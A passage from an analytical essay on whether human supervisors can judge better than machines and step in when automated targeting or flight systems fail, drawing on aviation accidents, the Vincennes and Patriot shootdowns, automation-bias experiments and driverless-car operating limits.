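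This arithmetic gives all errors equal weight, but in war they are seldom equally bad. If hitting the wrong truck is ten times as bad as letting a rocket truck go, a person who vetoes strikes does more good than harm as long as more than one veto in eleven is right. A person who orders strikes against the machine's advice must be right more than ten times in eleven. So the research on formulas is compatible with letting people stop an attack on a hunch, though it counts heavily against letting them start one. For an air-defence crew with a missile on the way, holding fire may be the worse mistake, in which case overriding the machine to hold fire requires more confidence than overriding it to shoot.

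### Simple rules when data are scarce

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist whose work Cummings cites, has argued for decades that simple rules of thumb can beat elaborate calculation under uncertainty. One of his favourite examples is how to divide savings among funds. The method that won Harry Markowitz a Nobel prize calculates the best mixture from each fund's expected return and variance, and the covariance of every pair. With 50 funds, that means estimating 50 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,325 numbers from past prices. The rule of thumb is to put a fiftieth of the money in each fund, which requires no estimates.

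In 2009, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested 14 methods of optimising a portfolio on seven sets of financial data and found that none was consistently better than dividing the money equally. They estimated that, with 50 funds, the standard method would need about 500 years of monthly prices to beat equal shares, and the market would have to behave the same way throughout.

Statisticians explain this by splitting a method's average squared error into parts:

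error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is the error that remains however much data a method receives, because the method is too crude to fit the facts. *Variance* is the error that comes from learning from one particular set of examples rather than another. Suppose a crude rule has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, while a flexible model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 300 divided by the number of examples. With 20 examples, the flexible model's error before noise is 1 + 15 = 16, which is worse than the crude rule's 9. With 100 examples it is 1 + 3 = 4, which is better. The flexible model has the lower error from 38 examples on. If an enemy changes tactics after every 20 encounters, the flexible model never gets enough relevant examples to outperform the crude rule.

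In Gigerenzer's comparisons, simple rules outperform complicated models that have too little data. People sometimes cite this work as evidence for human intuition over machines, but a computer can also follow a simple rule, such as dividing by 50, and an engineer can replace the complicated model with a simpler one. For a weapon that encounters an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, the simple rule might be to leave alone anything that has not fired. A person would still have to notice when the world has changed enough to make the simple rule the better choice, and Gigerenzer's examples do not establish that people reliably notice this.

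### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein was known for studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often right. After several years of trying to work out where they disagreed, they reported in 2009 that, to their surprise, they largely agreed. Intuition deserves trust if the environment contains regular cues to what will happen and the person has had long practice with prompt feedback from which to learn those cues. How confident the person feels is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

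Few combat tasks clearly meet both conditions. The sorting below is rough and rests on reasoning, not on experiments:

| Task | Regular cues? | Prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a damaged aircraft | Yes | Yes, mostly in simulators |
| Telling a missile from an aircraft on radar | Mostly | Yes, in exercises |
| Spotting a roadside bomb | Until the bombers change their method | Partly |
| Deciding whether an approaching driver means harm | Some | Yes, but attackers are rare |
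| Identifying one person in drone video | Few | Seldom |
| Predicting how an enemy government will react to a strike | Few | Slow, and mixed up with other causes |

Drone analysts get particularly poor feedback on their judgements. An analyst who dismisses an alarm usually never learns whether the object was a tank, and one who approves a strike may never learn who was in the building. After ten years, such an analyst has a lot of experience, but nobody has checked whether their intuitions are accurate.

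Premise 3 has a more awkward problem. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting expert intuition, regular cues and prompt feedback, are also nearly what an engineer needs to train a classifier, since feedback supplies correct labels. So the tasks on which expert intuition deserves most trust tend to be ones a machine can learn too, and in a truly novel situation these conditions give no reason to trust either the expert or the machine.

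People can make up for a lack of experience on the job with what they have learned outside it. A soldier who has never seen anyone surrender has seen many frightened people, and has had a lifetime of feedback on whether they read other people's feelings correctly. That experience may carry over to a battlefield, at least where the soldier knows the local customs. This advantage is plausible but hard to measure.

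### Two airliners in 2009

Cummings illustrates the use of human knowledge with the landing of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River. The Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, lost nearly all thrust in both engines, and climbed no higher than about 3,060 feet. It landed in the river a little over three minutes later, and all 155 people on board got out.

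The case is a fair test of the premise because nobody had prepared the pilots for it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), Airbus had designed the checklist for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet, because aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude. The pilots had no time to start the second part or the third, which covered ditching. The airline's simulator exercise began at 25,000 feet, and at least one engine always restarted.

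The investigators later asked pilots to try for a runway in a simulator. In the 15 usable runs in which the pilot turned back at once, eight landed successfully. One further run failed after a 35-second delay, which allowed for the time a real crew would need to understand what had happened and choose a course. A single run is weak evidence, but the other results already support the captain's decision. The simulator pilots knew what was coming and needed no time to decide, yet nearly half of their immediate attempts failed. Over New York, a failed attempt could have killed people on the ground as well. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the NTSB endorsed the captain's choice of the river over an airport.

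A computer that recognised the double engine failure immediately might have been able to turn back to LaGuardia in time, an option the captain did not have. Calculations with flight-planning software put the deadline for the turn at about 16 seconds after the bird strike, and the software needed less than a second to produce a plan. Whether the computer should have turned back is a matter of judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, because it depends on how someone weighs an intact landing against a crash in the city.

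Gigerenzer uses the same landing to illustrate a rule of thumb. A pilot can tell whether a gliding aircraft will reach a point on the ground by watching that point through the windscreen. If it rises, the aircraft will fall short. The rule replaces a calculation of speed, height, wind and drag. It works in a situation the pilot has never met, and a computer with a camera could follow it too.

The human part of the landing went less well where it depended on skill. The captain let the airspeed drop below what he intended, which the NTSB attributed partly to workload and stress, and the hard impact damaged the fuselage. In later simulator trials, pilots achieved the recommended touchdown angle in only one of twelve attempts. Cummings gives the automation some of the credit for the landing because it trimmed the aircraft and computed its best gliding speed. She also mentions a button that seals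 the hull for ditching, but this is a weaker example because the crew never reached the ditching part of the checklist.

Less than five months later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. According to the BEA, the French accident investigators, the initial problem was much smaller. Ice probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the speed on the left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds. The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed but never connected it with what they were seeing.

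Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. It then stalled, because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped when the airflow became so abnormal that the system treated its own speed readings as invalid. When the pilot briefly pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again, so anyone who trusted it could have concluded that he had just made matters worse. The crew never diagnosed the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

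Cummings says that these pilots lacked the necessary knowledge or expertise. The captain had nearly 11,000 flying hours and the copilot in the left seat more than 6,500, so the case fits her view that experts are people who have dealt with failures. FlightGlobal quotes the BEA as blaming startle and emotional shock for the excessive control movements, and a lack of training in high-altitude handling for making those movements worse. But Cummings's explanation is easier to apply after a crash than before one. The Hudson pilots had not trained for their emergency either, and someone who had seen only the two crews' records might not have guessed which would cope.

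The pilots' own perception also differed greatly between the two flights. Over New York it was daylight, the loss of thrust was obvious, and the captain could see the river. Flight 447 was in cloud over the Atlantic at night, and its instruments contradicted one another. When its sensors failed, the autopilot gave control to pilots who depended on the same sensors. These two accidents suggest, but cannot prove, that Cummings's rule also applies to people, whose judgement is only as good as their perception of the situation.

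### People under fire

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. Members of the ship's crew reported the airliner, an Airbus, as an F-14 fighter descending towards them, when it was actually climbing on its scheduled route. About seven minutes after takeoff, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

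The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing. The Navy's investigators concluded that crew members under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had been following the same aircraft and did not consider it a threat. The crew were therefore wrong about the altitude even though the system's data were correct, which is the reverse of what we would expect from premise 3.

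Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has cited the Vincennes in arguing for autonomous weapons. He argues that a robot feels no fear or anger and has no need to protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence where a frightened soldier would shoot first. It also doesn't have to fall into scenario fulfilment. Arkin thinks robots might therefore come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

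His argument has merit, and critics who compare robots with an ideal soldier do not answer it, but it has two weaknesses. First, waiting is acceptable for a robot only if nobody else is at risk, and a computer in charge of the Vincennes would have had several hundred sailors to defend. Second, a lack of fear does not make a machine's perception more accurate. The Air Force's targeting program felt no fear, but it was still overconfident and made mistakes.

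Critics also reply that a combatant's intent, or an attempt to surrender, shows only in context. Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon, argues this from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. A child crouching at the roadside might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window might be hanging out washing or taking aim. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean, high altitude or structured airspace. But he believes that more data and computing power will not make up for their lack of judgement in close combat on the ground.

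He supports this with a story about a human error. In August 2009 his platoon had been fighting in the mountains of Afghanistan for twenty hours. Intercepted radio messages indicated the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He ordered his men to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

How strongly three agreeing sources support a conclusion depends on whether their errors are independent. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and the odds were even to begin with, their agreement makes them 98.5 per cent likely to be right. If all three are bound to be right or wrong together, the figure is 80 per cent, the same as for a single report. Ramos's sources may not have been independent, because the intercepts gave everyone a reason to expect the enemy, and people who expect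 the enemy tend to see him. A commander in the middle of a firefight cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Ramos thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. All his inputs agreed with each other, so a contradiction would have had to come from another source, most obviously a display of each Ranger's position. Tracking one's own radios is far easier than recognising an enemy at a distance. His account makes a good case for giving commanders such software, but it does little to show that people judge well in ground combat. Ramos also told his commander at once that the decision had been his. A reader may want a human to decide for that reason alone, but this is an argument about responsibility, and it would hold even if the human made more mistakes than a machine.

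The claim about context remains plausible but largely untested. Settling it would require showing soldiers and software the same scenes, with known outcomes, and counting how often each misread them.

### Machines that forecast

A few years ago, a defender of premise 3 could have pointed to forecasting. Questions about elections, wars and oil prices are often one-off, with incomplete evidence and no agreed formula, and skilled people answered them better than any machine. In February 2026, professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus were still ahead of the best AI systems, but the platform projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

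The gap between AI systems and the best human forecasters has closed quickly. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern novel, one-off events. The institute adds that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, so the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

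On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, beating hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth, and the developer of the winning AI had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The questions covered only about four months, and the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world.

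These results weaken the general claim that people cope better with uncertainty. A forecaster who works with one of the AI firms offers an explanation in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published in his newsletter, *Telling the Future*. He writes that machines' judgement is still generally worse than people's, because machines lack the feel for how things tend to go that people get from living. But he has come to think that this matters less than he once believed, because people often use judgement as a shortcut when the full analysis would take too long, and a machine that does a week's research in half an hour does not need the shortcut. His firm's system, for example, read election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

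Forecasting systems work from written sources, on questions that somebody has worded carefully so that the answer will be clear. A platoon under fire cannot wait half an hour for a forecast, and its enemy does not publish results for the system to use. Forecasting systems are therefore a better model for a planning staff than for a weapon that has to interpret a scene in seconds.

The evidence is incomplete even for planners. A commander mostly wants to compare what will happen if he destroys a bridge with what will happen if he leaves it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts thought AI systems still trailed the best human forecasters, and were preparing a better test. Long-range forecasts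 are also unproven, because testing them would take decades.

According to the same essay, the best human and machine forecasters have both underestimated the progress of AI year after year, perhaps because both start from how often something has happened before and adjust only slightly. That method works only while events resemble the past. If this is typical, a situation that is new to everyone makes both people and machines unreliable and gives people no special advantage.

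### What a person can add

The evidence supports some narrow advantages for people over machines under uncertainty, but it does not show that people are better whenever uncertainty is high. Premise 3 therefore fails as a general statement.

People have to decide how serious a mistake would be, and for some targets they cannot decide in advance. A commander can set a confidence threshold today for attacking rocket launchers parked in an empty desert. But for a truck outside a clinic, the right threshold may depend on who has moved into the clinic since morning, what the attack is meant to achieve and whether it can wait.

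A person can also stop an attack because of a fact that nobody built into the software. Research on such "broken-leg" overrides suggests that many of these vetoes will be mistaken, but a force can tolerate many mistaken vetoes where holding fire does little harm. The ability to recognise fear, play or surrender is probably another advantage of human judgement, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

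A person may also have sources of information that the machine lacks. An officer can telephone the clinic or ask the patrol that drove past it an hour ago. This advantage disappears if the officer has only the same video as the software and no time to ask anyone.

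## Whether a human supervisor can step in when the machine fails

Cummings's fourth premise is that a human can intervene in time to affect the decision. An officer who could telephone the clinic, for example, can protect it only by acting before the weapon fires. Machines often give no sign that their perception has failed. Even when one does, its supervisor has to be paying attention, work out what is happening and take over, perhaps within seconds.

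Military writers describe the supervisor's role by its place in the loop of sensing, deciding and acting. *Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023) takes the usual three labels from a 2015 paper by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. With a human *in the loop*, a weapon fires only after a person approves, as at level 5 of the ten-level scale. With a human *on the loop*, it fires unless a person stops it, as at level 6. With the human *out of the loop*, which covers levels 7 to 10, nobody can intervene before it fires. A supervisor who hears about the first shot may still be able to prevent the second.

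The labels describe a person's authority. A supervisor who has fallen asleep beside a working veto button is still on the loop.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why supervisors find it so hard to take over. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the cockpit. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator with those they could not work out how to automate. The operator therefore has to do the hardest part of the job without the practice that the easy part used to provide.

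Physical skill fades first. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has spent years watching a computer make those adjustments may have become a novice again. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual.

People also forget knowledge they don't use. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, experience the next generation would never have. Imagery analysts could face the same problem. Those who searched raw drone video before Maven know what a tank under a net looks like, but a recruit who has only confirmed or dismissed the software's suggestions may not.

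The operator also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge reported that manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must respond to a sudden alarm gets no such preparation.

Watching for trouble is no easier. Bainbridge, like Cummings after her, wrote that people can stay attentive for only about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail in obvious ways.

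Bainbridge's most serious objection is that when engineers install a computer because it decides better than the operator, they give the operator an impossible task by asking them to notice when it has decided wrongly. For perception that is a little too strong, since people and vision models tend to make different mistakes. But an analyst who disagrees with the model still has to know which of them to trust.

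*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields in which technology plays a critical role and found that these problems remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

### When the automation stops

Experiments broadly support Bainbridge. The most useful evidence comes from an analysis that pooled 18 of them, each comparing at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The researchers ranked the systems within each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely people's performance followed the ranking. A score of +1 means performance rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

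More automation clearly helped while it worked, with an average score of +0.51. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34, and their awareness of the situation also declined (−0.29). These last two results are barely statistically significant, and in one experiment the degree of automation made no difference on any measure.

The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing an action for them. In targeting, that is the step from software that marks vehicles on a screen to software that recommends which one to strike. A force that wants its analysts to be able to take over should therefore be more cautious about software that recommends strikes, even if both kinds are equally accurate.

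Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the criteria for choosing these 18 studies were reasonable, but doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex system. They think that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody can deduce their behaviour from their parts. A network of drones, analysts and headquarters is complex. The experiments show a real danger, but nobody should use the scores to predict how much worse a targeting cell will perform when its software fails.

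### Following bad advice

Targeting software will usually fail by giving a wrong answer while it keeps running, which is less obvious than a breakdown. The supervisor may accept the answer without checking it enough, an error called *automation bias*. This can mean acting on a false detection, or failing to act because the software raised no alarm. People can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

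Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was correct.

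Participants who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. However, these figures include every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so they measure how much people relied on the AI and don't show how often they relied on it too much.

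Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to the AI's answer about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and AI background. The cadets also followed well-tested advisers nearly twice as often as untested ones, while the public followed both at nearly the same rate.

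This is encouraging for armies, and Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain it. But the cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft. During practice they got 77 per cent right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is about what guessing would achieve. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to resist advice. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but training in the task itself may still matter as much as training in AI.

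Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure is less convincing because it may include many people who simply kept an answer that the AI had confirmed. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their 516 trials for the cadets nearly equal the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent = 519).

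Neither experiment closely resembled the work of a targeting cell. The participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an analyst who uses Maven sees video that the software has already marked. The AI was also wrong about half the time, while a system in service may be wrong so rarely that people stop checking its output. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The true rate among operators could therefore be well above 8 per cent, and no experiment on serving operators with a mature system has settled the question.

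### Whether the pair does better than either alone

A supervisor who sometimes accepts bad advice may still improve the result overall. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and the results varied a great deal between experiments.

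Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same kind of participants, the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Best possible, if errors are independent |
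|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows the calculated share of cases in which at least one of the two would be right. For the birds, both would be wrong in 27 per cent × 19 per cent, or about 5 per cent, of cases, so someone who always knew which answer to believe would reach 95 per cent. The participants came close. With the hotel reviews they could have reached 88 per cent, but they overruled the AI in the wrong cases and scored lower than the AI alone.

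Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. On average, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. This weakens the case for adding a confidence score to the screen to help a weak supervisor.

The participants in these experiments included doctors, students and paid online workers, who were scored on measures such as accuracy. The experiments do not show whether a person should be able to veto a strike for moral reasons, or because of a fact the software never received. But if the supervisor is there to catch errors of perception, the result raises a problem for Cummings's rule, because adding a human approver to a detector that is more accurate than the human may make an army's targeting worse than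 if it used the detector alone.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the AI gave advice and the person made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance. Cummings's approach is closer to this divided arrangement, so the discouraging overall average does not count fully against it.

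### Why a good record makes the supervisor worse

Even an alert and sensible supervisor will learn to defer to a reliable machine. Suppose the machine makes a yes-or-no decision and is wrong once in 1,000 cases, while the supervisor is right 95 per cent of the time and the two make errors independently. In 100,000 cases, the supervisor correctly disagrees with 95 of the machine's 100 errors, but also wrongly disagrees with 4,995 of its correct answers. The machine is wrong in fewer than 2 per cent of these disagreements, so the supervisor has good reason to defer.

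Now the army moves to a snowy region, where the machine is wrong in 20 per cent of cases. If the supervisor still sees as well as before, they disagree with the machine correctly in 19,000 of 100,000 cases and wrongly in 4,000, so about 83 per cent of the disagreements are machine errors. The supervisor should overrule the machine nearly every time they disagree, but years of experience have taught them to trust it over their own judgement, and nothing on the screen shows that it has become less reliable.

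Cummings's rule tends to leave a supervisor poorly prepared to step in when the situation changes. It lets a machine act alone where the machine is reliable, so the supervisor sees hardly any errors, gets little practice and gets used to deferring to it. This does not make the rule wrong, since an unreliable machine would be worse in normal use. But a designer cannot count the supervisor as a safeguard merely because the machine has worked well for years under supervision.

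### How long a handover takes

A *handover*, the transfer of a task from machine to human while it is under way, succeeds only if

time available ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

Crews need more time to respond in an emergency than to react in a timed test. Investigators allowed 35 seconds for the Hudson River crew, who were already awake and at the controls. Suppose an air-defence crew also needs 35 seconds, and its radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away. At 250 metres a second, the missile would arrive in 80 seconds, leaving the crew enough time to decide. At 800 metres a second, it would arrive in 25 seconds, too soon for a crew that began assessing the threat only when the radar detected it.

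In research on cars, a supervisor's ability to step in depends heavily on what they were doing beforehand. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviewed experiments on cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front, and on cars that also steer. With both systems, drivers who were busy with something else were less aware of the situation than drivers in full control. According to the review, drivers can turn to other tasks in a highly automated car but must still watch the road when using cruise control. At 120 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes three seconds to look up and grasp the wheel travels 100 metres before beginning to respond.

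Partial automation does not always make drivers less attentive. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, and others found a mental workload similar to that of manual driving. A military supervisor may have less choice about where to look, because armies automate partly so that one operator can manage several drones. The operator will usually be busy with another drone when one needs help.

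Bainbridge advised matching the response to the speed of the failure. If operators have several minutes, they can work out what is happening. If they have less, they may be able to gain time with actions they have rehearsed until automatic. If the failure takes only a few seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

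Holding fire is a safe default for a strike drone but not for an air-defence battery, which may let an attack through if it holds fire and may kill a friendly pilot if it shoots.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the US-led invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing its crew of two. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot.

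Patriot has to distinguish aircraft from ballistic missiles and from missiles that home in on radar. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the causes included failures in its automated tracking and in its identification friend or foe system, which sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Established practice made the problem worse by favouring the automated settings.

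Iraq's air force stayed on the ground while the coalition flew tens of thousands of sorties, so friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. At that base rate, most alarms could be false even if the system rarely erred. But a crew who believed a missile was coming at their own radar had seconds to decide whether to overrule the system, and might die if they wrongly did so.

If the crews' organisation expected them to rely on the automated settings, they were following its practice, so blaming them for automation bias would be too simple. Kahn and colleagues argue that, with AI in general, senior people are at fault when they write procedures that require personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Testing individual operators for bias would not have revealed this fault.

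The shootings also did not depend on machine learning. A 2026 policy paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, describes Patriot as a system of fixed if–then rules whose logic engineers could trace after an accident. By Cummings's definition, it was automated, not autonomous. Its supervisors still failed to prevent the deaths of three friendly airmen. A learned system would probably be harder to supervise because its errors are harder to anticipate.

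### Iran and the school at Minab

The Patriot crews had to judge a few fast objects, while the difficulty in the 2026 campaign against Iran was the number of targets. The United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 in the first four days, according to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an opinion piece that calls for binding international rules. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used Maven extensively to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

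Software of this kind also reduces the number of people who look at each target. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, a US Army corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people had to check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour day, they would have less than ten minutes for each. If a proper check took an hour, checking them all in that time would take 125 people. The force in the Iran campaign may have had far more staff, and planners could have checked many fixed targets in advance, though a target checked a year earlier may have changed since.

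During this campaign, a strike hit a school in the town of Minab. Hehir gives the toll as nearly 200 children and teachers. She writes that the incident "has been blamed primarily on human error" and treats it as a case of faulty intelligence that people acted on too quickly. Outdated data, a misread image or an overlooked note would fit that description.

AI's role in the strike has not been established. US officials have confirmed that AI assisted air strikes in Iran, but that does not show that software proposed this building. Software may have proposed it, passed on an old database entry that people had written, or sped up the work so much that nobody checked the entry. AI may also have played no part. A better classifier would help only if software proposed the building. If a person had entered the building as a military site years earlier, even a perfect detector of buildings would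 not have exposed the mistake.

Human error does not rule out a role for software, because a person can make the final mistake by approving what the software showed them. A group of US senators wrote to the Secretary of Defense in March to ask about the bombing, but the answer may be hard to find. According to Hehir, when the department was asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. If a force does not record which targets its software proposed, nobody can later work out how often its supervisors caught the software's errors.

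There is a similar dispute about Gaza. Hehir writes that operators there spent mere seconds verifying a target before approving a strike. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of this kind about Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected combatants, were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, giving operators more time would have changed little, because the important decision was the commanders' choice of threshold.

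Witnesses told a congressional hearing in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). ARI goes further and argues that on-the-loop supervision becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. The experiments make that a reasonable fear, but they do not show that it always happens. The cadets, at least, rejected most of the wrong advice they received.

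### More time, training and independent information

ARI proposes that US law guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react at once.

A five-second minimum delay would give a supervisor time to press the veto button, but rarely enough time to judge whether to press it. Participants in the aircraft experiments had seven or ten seconds to compare three features of one picture, and the analyst who noticed a shepherd walking towards a planned drone strike took 40 seconds. The exemption for defensive systems would presumably also cover Patriot, whose supervisors lacked time in 2003. A longer minimum would do little harm in attacks on fixed targets, since a building will still be there in ten minutes, but it can amount to a ban on firing at moving targets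 and incoming missiles.

Extra time helps only people who know what to look for, which they can learn by practising on cases in which the software is wrong. Bainbridge recommended simulators, or a short period of manual control in every shift. For a targeting cell, that might mean searching video for an hour a day without the software's markings. She warned against making the real computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also thought it ironic that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

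Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* extends her criticism to training, procedures and design, which can also add to the problems they are meant to solve.

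Training also goes out of date when the software changes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that pursue goals, choose their own sources and keep a memory of earlier work. Such a system may behave differently from one week to the next without any announced update, so an analyst who learned its weaknesses in March may be looking for the wrong ones in June. Operators can learn how far to rely on it only if somebody keeps measuring its performance.

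The most promising remedy is to give supervisors information that does not come from the machine they are checking. Kahn and colleagues cite research that favours designs that have people verify the software's output independently. An analyst could record a judgement of the raw image before seeing the software's answer, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. A supervisor checking a building might use a recent photograph from another source or call somebody who knows the town, since rereading the same database entry would not reveal an error in it.

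Independent checking takes up much of the time that automation saves. Bainbridge described a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. A force that strikes 1,000 targets a day but can properly check only 100 has to leave most of them unchecked, hire many more analysts or strike fewer targets. It could give the full check to buildings in towns and a lighter one to missile launchers in open desert, but it would first have to know which sites are which, and that information can also be out of date.

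## Restricting where a system operates: the evidence from driverless cars

A force that cannot properly check every target could instead keep its machines' level of autonomy but use them only where it has good reason to think they perceive well. Driverless taxis work this way. They have nobody at the wheel, but they operate only on certain streets and in certain weather. Because US regulators require their operators to report crashes, the taxis have also produced the largest public record of how machine perception performs in an open environment.

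### Operating conditions

A system's *operating conditions* are the places, times, weather and speeds it is approved for. Engineers call them its operational design domain. For a driverless taxi, they might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 40 miles an hour, by day or night, in rain but not in snow.

The car industry has its own scale of automation, unrelated to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute of the US car insurers, explains this scale. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while a driver watches constantly. At Level 3, the driver does not have to watch but must take over on request. A Level 4 car drives without supervision under certain conditions, and a Level 5 car, which does not yet exist, would do so under all conditions. Cars at Levels 4 and 5 therefore have the same freedom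 and differ only in where and when they may use it.

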